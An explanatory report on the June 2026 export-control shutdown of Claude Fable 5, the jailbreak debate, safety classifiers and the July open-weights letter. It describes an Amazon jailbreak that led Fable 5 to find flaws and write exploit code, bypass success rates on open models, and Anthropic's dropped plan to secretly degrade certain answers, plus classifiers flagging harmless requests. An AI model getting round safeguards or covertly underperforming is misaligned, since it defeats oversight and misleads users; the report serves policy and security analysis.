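# Anthropic, the July 2026 open-weights letter and the June order against Claude Fable 5

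## Open weights, closed models and the companies involved

Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In June 2026 it objected to a US export-control order that led it to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. In July it was the only leading AI lab that did not sign an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Critics said the letter's argument was the same one Anthropic had made for itself a month earlier. Whether they are right depends partly on how much technical control a developer keeps over a model once other people are using it.

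### Weights, and what publishing them changes

A language model such as Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training is the expensive part, and afterwards anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The biggest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. But a company can rent the machines, and smaller models run on a single server or even one graphics chip.

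An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download, run and modify. Open source is a stricter term, which the researcher Nathan Lambert, in a Harvard lecture (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*), reserves for releases that also include the training data and code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the information about training data that the usual definition requires. Most releases come with a licence. Some licences permit nearly everything, while Kimi K3's requires businesses that run the model as a service to sign a separate agreement above a $20 million revenue threshold. These licences are contracts, however, and don't physically prevent anyone from breaking their terms.

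With a closed model, the file stays on servers that the developer controls. Customers type into an app, or connect their own software through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can record it, refuse it, change the model behind it or shut down the whole service. Anthropic changed its policy on some Fable 5 requests within the model's first two days. It had planned to lower the quality of answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at building advanced language models. Researchers protested. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that by the following evening Anthropic had dropped the secrecy and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

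Publishing the weights ends that kind of control. The developer cannot see what people ask of a downloaded copy. It can release a corrected version, but neither that release nor an order to the developer will remove the copies people already have. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing the requests the developer trained it to refuse, a risk that the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses. Both sides of the open-weights debate accept these limits but disagree about what policy should follow. Even the July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

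Open models appeal to users largely because the developer gives up control of them. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines need not send its data to a supplier. It can adapt the model to its own work, and it keeps the model if the supplier raises prices, changes the terms or receives a government order, as Anthropic did in June. Open models are usually cheaper too. In September 2026, by Mozilla's figures, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index of ability, at 60% of the price. The cost of running the hardware can offset the savings, and 27% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure and computing costs as a difficulty. Half of the developers used both open and closed models.

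### Jailbreaks, safety classifiers and distillation

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as help with a particular coding task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, such as most of a model's hacking abilities. The difference mattered in June because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government had evidence only of a narrow jailbreak.

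Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and independent evidence supports this view. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several defences, including safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge potentially harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers flag something, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic set them so cautiously that in launch week the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks and prevent them.

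Classifiers and logs of this kind run on the developer's servers, separately from the model, so a download of the weights does not include them. A responsible business can add its own, but an attacker has no reason to. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of simple bypass techniques on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. The techniques succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison calls for some care because Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, provides an outside check on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, as opposed to its safeguards. Its own assessment, published twelve days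 earlier, ranked the model first among open-weight models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to the other model's weights, so a rival can distil a closed model by becoming a customer and asking it many questions. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling Claude, but developers also routinely use the technique on their own models, often to make a small model behave like a large one.

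### Why an export control can apply inside the United States

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how go to foreign recipients. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers many of these controls. Its rules also apply inside the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to Brazil, on the reasoning that people take their knowledge with them when they leave. Under the bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Holders of a US green card are exempt.

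The June order followed the same logic. It barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The usual application process suits such an order poorly. An ordinary deemed-export application covers one named person and comes with a passport, a visa and a résumé. This works for an engineer joining a factory, but Anthropic said Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. The company did not try to sort them by nationality and turned the models off for everyone.

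### Anthropic and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, founded in 2021 and led by chief executive Dario Amodei, sells access to its closed Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called it the world's most valuable startup and reported that it was preparing to list on the stock market. Its largest rivals, OpenAI and Google, also earn their money mainly from closed models, but both have published some open weights (OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma). Anthropic offers Claude only as a service, so limits on open-weight models would not restrict any of its own products and might hold back cheaper competitors, as its critics often point out.

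Anthropic has also kept some of its own models from the general public. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists some of the flaws it found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Criminals could also use such a model to find flaws, so Anthropic decided against a general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access so that they can repair their systems first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in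 usage credits.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Partners had by then found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Zhipu released the first such model, GLM-5.3, in August, sooner than predicted. Fasano and colleagues judged that it could, like Mythos Preview, build complete cyberattack tools on its own.

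Anthropic then released Fable 5 on 9 June, selling the same level of ability to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, to a restricted group. The export-control order came three days later. In October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

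### Who publishes open weights, and how far behind they are

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where the main publishers are Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In the West, Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral have long published weights, and Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with a large model called Ergo. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Seven of those eight were Chinese. The ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it probably overstates how widely open models are used.

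Estimates of the gap in ability range from about three months to most of a year, depending on what is measured. The most recent, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compares the date of each leading open model's score on a common index with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, matched Fable 5, which was then 177 days old. Earlier in the year the research organisation Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months.

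Other measurements are less favorable to open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the top open model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. That difference would make sense if training on the public tests raised some open models' scores. All these figures compare only released models. As Mythos Preview shows, a closed lab may have a stronger model than any it sells, in which case the true gap is larger than the published one.

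### Dates, February to October 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of Claude |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 28 May | Anthropic announces its $965 billion valuation |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The June order arrives; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers |
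| Around 1 July | The two models return after nearly three weeks offline |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 24 July | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publish the July letter |
| 25–26 July | Google and OpenAI add their names |
| 27 July | Amodei publishes Anthropic's answer |
| 28 July | AI company employees petition the US government for tools to pace AI development |
| August | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 |
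| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own analysis of GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens its three-level access scheme for security professionals |

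## The June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night it was unavailable to everyone. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected. Government testers had also tried to break the model's safeguards before the release, as had the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. Anthropic said this testing and its own took thousands of hours in total.

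Relations between Anthropic and the administration were strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

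A finding by Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, triggered the order. In launch week, Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

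*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so Amazon employees' joke that their company had "snitched" may be unfair. It remains unclear whether the tests were Amazon's idea.

On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, called Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

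The order was narrower than the shutdown that followed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, and that it covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside the country. It did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. The government therefore did not ban Fable 5 outright, although, if the official's account of the phone call is right, Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown.

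### Where the two accounts conflict

The administration says Anthropic left it no choice. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness".

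An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details of the threat.

These accounts differ on what happened early on Friday. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, while Anthropic's source said the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before the ultimatum. Both could be true if officials made this request without explaining why, but nobody has said so on the record. An official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, but a source close to the company said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

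The dispute over whether Amodei refused to cooperate may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's source denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. But Amodei resisted taking the model down and spent the calls arguing that the finding was minor. Officials who already considered it serious could easily have taken that as a refusal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

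Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the directive did not specify the security concern. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company was therefore objecting to how the government had made its case, though by Friday evening it had a good idea of what that case was.

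Officials gave several reasons for the order, so it is hard to tell whether a quick fix would have prevented it. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks, and no change to Fable 5 could have met that condition. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another concern, that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Sacks denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic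 in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

### Anthropic's case against the order

Anthropic published its objections that same Friday evening. It argued first that the finding was narrow, because no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and the technique Anthropic had seen turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably appear. It had designed its safeguards to keep any bypass either narrow or very expensive to produce, and relied on monitoring to catch those that worked.

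Administration officials disputed this, telling Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The best outside evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had worked with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and that turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, meaning code that shows a flaw is real, but that only the restricted Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that Amazon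 was not claiming that Fable 5 could search a whole operating system kernel for bugs.

Anthropic also claimed that other models could do the same. On 12 June it named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave fuller results. It reported that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested matched Fable 5 on the one exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's small, cheap model), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Kimi K2.7 is one of Moonshot's open-weight models, so no American order could withdraw it.

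Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but they address the charge as Amazon's report presented it. They are less informative about what Amazon didn't try. A weak model and a strong one will both find an easy bug, so the test doesn't show how much they differ on hard ones. If the same technique had worked on more difficult code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Haiku or Kimi would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models, and Moussouris and Stamos give reasons to believe it. The officials' worry was still reasonable to check, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

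Anthropic also argued that defenders do this kind of work every day. Moussouris denied that the technique was a bypass at all. She argued that the prompts worked because they were legitimate defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not stop the model from answering them without making it worse at repairing software. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. But the same work also helps attackers. Stamos acknowledged that a proof of concept can show them how to break into a system, even though security teams need it to understand what they are defending against.

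Anthropic's broadest claim was that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This follows if every model has narrow jailbreaks, as nearly everyone in the field accepts. But the administration was not applying the standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the government first. The implied rule is that a jailbreak matters when the underlying model is dangerous enough. That rule would not have covered most models on sale in June, but it would cover more every few months as rivals caught up. Anthropic's prediction was therefore exaggerated for June but looks more plausible over a year or two.

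Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic had a strong case on process. The executive order on AI testing that Trump had signed ten days earlier was voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing, yet one person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, least of all ones that people use through an API. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. No court ruled on the question before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's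 concession that government may block releases became important in July, when critics compared its June statement with its refusal to sign the industry letter on open weights.

### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. It had just over 40 signatures that evening and 126 when SC Media counted them, including those of at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included Joe Levy of the security company Sophos, Google's Abhishek Arya, who founded a project that tests open-source software for bugs, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

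The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Like Anthropic, they said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could reproduce what Amazon had found. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private. Taking Fable 5 away from defenders, they argued, would therefore leave them less time to repair software while attackers kept working. They also asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with no more restriction than public safety requires.

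The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it looks, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without seeing Amazon's paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The others were endorsing the general view that ordinary code review never justifies an export control, a view they were well qualified to hold. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories now played down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. That second point doesn't apply to Fable 5, which anyone could use until the shutdown, though its launch-week safeguards were so strict that, according to the signatories, security people joked about them.

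The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* raised the possibility that commercial rivalry played a part, which the signatories had not mentioned, because Amazon reported the flaw while also being Anthropic's investor and cloud host. Nothing published so far supports that suspicion. Jassy's remark that all the leading models worried him counts against it, as does Amazon's large stake in Anthropic's success.

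### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled with the controls still in place. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a wake-up call for countries that depend on others for their technology. The Chinese lab Zhipu launched a new model the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American AI. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web.

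In Washington, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had arrived wanting to prove that it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this group as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, so officials seem by then to have cared at least as much about who was using the system as about how well its safeguards worked. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

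The main technical change was a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Fable 5 now flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defence. Oddly, blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities, so if Opus 4.8 answers, the user may get much the same help from an older model.

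Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to the official's account in Axios, however, CAISI found Anthropic's first changes insufficient. These accounts could both be true if CAISI considered the safeguards strong by industry standards but too weak for a model of this class. Both come from parties to the dispute, and each party reported the part of CAISI's opinion that supported its own position.

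Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises the settlement's conditions from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove points out that this is a risk for the company's planned stock market listing, because investors must now consider that the government could switch off its best products again.

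Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its misuse reports before publication and provide computing power for government research. Some of this work was already under way, since Anthropic had collaborated with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The company also repeated its 12 June demand more diplomatically, asking for strong regulation to set these rules and apply them equally to every frontier developer.

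### The safety margin and the severity score

Much of the dispute was over what counts as a safeguard failure. Classifiers sometimes misjudge requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. A dangerous request then has to look much more harmless than it is to get through. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones the system exists to stop. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique breached only that margin.

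That description fits most of the finding, but not all of it equally well. In a later post, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and nearly everything in Amazon's report was of this kind. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block, and in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris regarded such code as a way to test repairs. Whether it falls within the margin or beyond it depends on how much it matters that even Haiku 4.5 could write it.

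Anthropic's proposed severity score deals with exactly this question. The company drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners after the June order had shown that developers and officials had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the results. On the published criteria, the Amazon finding would come out roughly like this:

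| Measure | What it captures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | None, if Anthropic's tests are right: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack | Low: Moussouris describes several manual steps |
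| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Low while Amazon's paper was private, high after the press described the method |

The last three rows do not affect the finding, because under Anthropic's rules a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. An assessor may raise a final score for special reasons, such as a flaw in the model that would take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

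The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first measure, where Anthropic and the administration disagreed. Anthropic's scale grades what a jailbreak has been shown to do. Officials were more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, and a technique that scores zero on easy bugs could score higher if someone later used it to find hard ones. Scores also depend on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, each capable open-weight model released without safeguards lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in closed models. The scale is a sensible measure of added risk, but a low score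 may only mean that attackers can already get the ability elsewhere.

### The request to OpenAI

The government turned to the next model before a shared standard was in place. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. A source cited by Axios said that OpenAI had no view into Anthropic's negotiations and was holding its own daily technical discussions with officials. Axios reported on 3 July that GPT-5.6 was still on hold.

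This time officials made a request before the public launch, whereas they had issued the order against Anthropic three days after its launch. OpenAI's case supports part of Anthropic's warning about precedent, since a second leading lab had now held back a model at the government's request. It also weakens the theory that the administration was simply retaliating against Anthropic, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration.

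## The July letter and who signed it

### What prompted it

By mid-July the administration was turning its attention to open-weight models from China. Semafor reported that on 14 July a senior White House official declined to rule out executive action over them. Two days later Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts inside the government to keep such models out of American companies.

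Officials had already tried several times in 2025 to act against Chinese AI, according to Axios's sources. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with the foreign organisations it names. Two security offices considered a public warning. The White House looked at an executive order that would have made American companies vouch for the security of any Chinese model they hosted and bear the cost of a breach. Commerce also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared slowing innovation blocked all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction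 with Beijing.

Nobody in government had publicly proposed banning open weights as such. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. In the week of the letter, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open development but condemned covert copying of American models, according to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

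Many supporters of open models blamed the closed labs. Sacks wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that such labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months, but did not name a lab. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that leaders at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about Chinese models and said they wanted a level playing field. That is lobbying, but it doesn't prove that either company asked for a ban.

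The June order against Fable 5 gave open-model supporters another reason to worry. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought it reasonable to fear limits on open models after the order. The signatories also had a deadline in mind. Forkast noted that the letter appeared three days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights and eight days before the White House was to finish a framework for testing new models.

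### The argument, claim by claim

The letter, which Microsoft and Nvidia both host, opens with the free and open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet. The signatories ask Americans to judge the country's position in AI by how widely the technology spreads through the economy, not by a single leading model. The comparison with software is weaker than they suggest, because a programmer can read open-source code and see what it does, while even specialists only partly understand a model's weights.

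The signatories next make an economic case. They argue that open weights widen access because a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training one, and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs it. They also see more competition, both among developers and among the companies that sell cloud services, chips and applications. Customers, they argue, gain control and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter does not mention Fable 5's users, who had just experienced the effects of such dependence.

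These are the least disputed claims in the letter, and Amodei accepted most of them in his reply. Even critics of Chinese models support the point about access. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies were choosing those models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The point about competition is more awkward for a letter on American leadership. The signatories never name China, but most of the best open models in July were Chinese, so much of the rivalry they praised came from there.

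On safety, the signatories concede "real and distinct risks", chiefly that released weights are hard to trace or recall. They say prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. Even if defenders gain more than attackers, which is disputed, this argument does not address the difficulty of recalling weights. It also leaves out the options between a ban and no restriction, such as testing a model before its weights go online.

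The signatories then point out that closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If a few companies hold the most advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. The June shutdown, which began with one government letter, illustrates this and supports the case for having several suppliers, open or closed. It is weaker support for the claim that openness makes AI safer, which the signatories hedge with "may".

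Last, the signatories defend distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. They ask officials not to confuse it with misappropriation, and recommend targeted legal and commercial remedies for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Willison found this defence the only surprising part of the letter. The signatories do not say how to tell distillation from misappropriation. Kratsios had objected that week to distillation that was large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing proprietary technology, a rough test that a company could accept and still sign the letter.

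### What it asks for and what it leaves out

The signatories ask policymakers for three main things: more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and no "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want attention to the applications built on models. They name no bill, agency or sum of money.

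The key word in the letter is "premature", which the signatories do not define. They set no level of ability above which a developer should hold back a model's weights, and they do not propose requiring developers to test models before release. They do not mention biological weapons or distinguish between American and Chinese models. They do favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a demanding standard for open weights, because by the time someone has demonstrated a harm, copies are already in circulation and nobody can recall them.

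This vagueness probably helped the letter gather signatures. A company that wants the government to test the most dangerous models could sign because it does not consider such testing premature, and a company that opposes any testing could sign too. The long list of signatories therefore shows broad opposition to an early crackdown on open weights, but it is little evidence of what they would accept for a model as capable at hacking as Mythos.

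### From 25 signatures to more than 270

Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Microsoft's website hosts the text and the growing list of signatories. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted the letter on X hours before Nvidia's Jensen Huang did, according to State of AI. But Huang drew most of the attention by making the letter the subject of his first post on X, which had 63.2 million views, according to PPC Land. Axios accordingly described the letter as led by Huang, although Microsoft seems to have done more to organise it.

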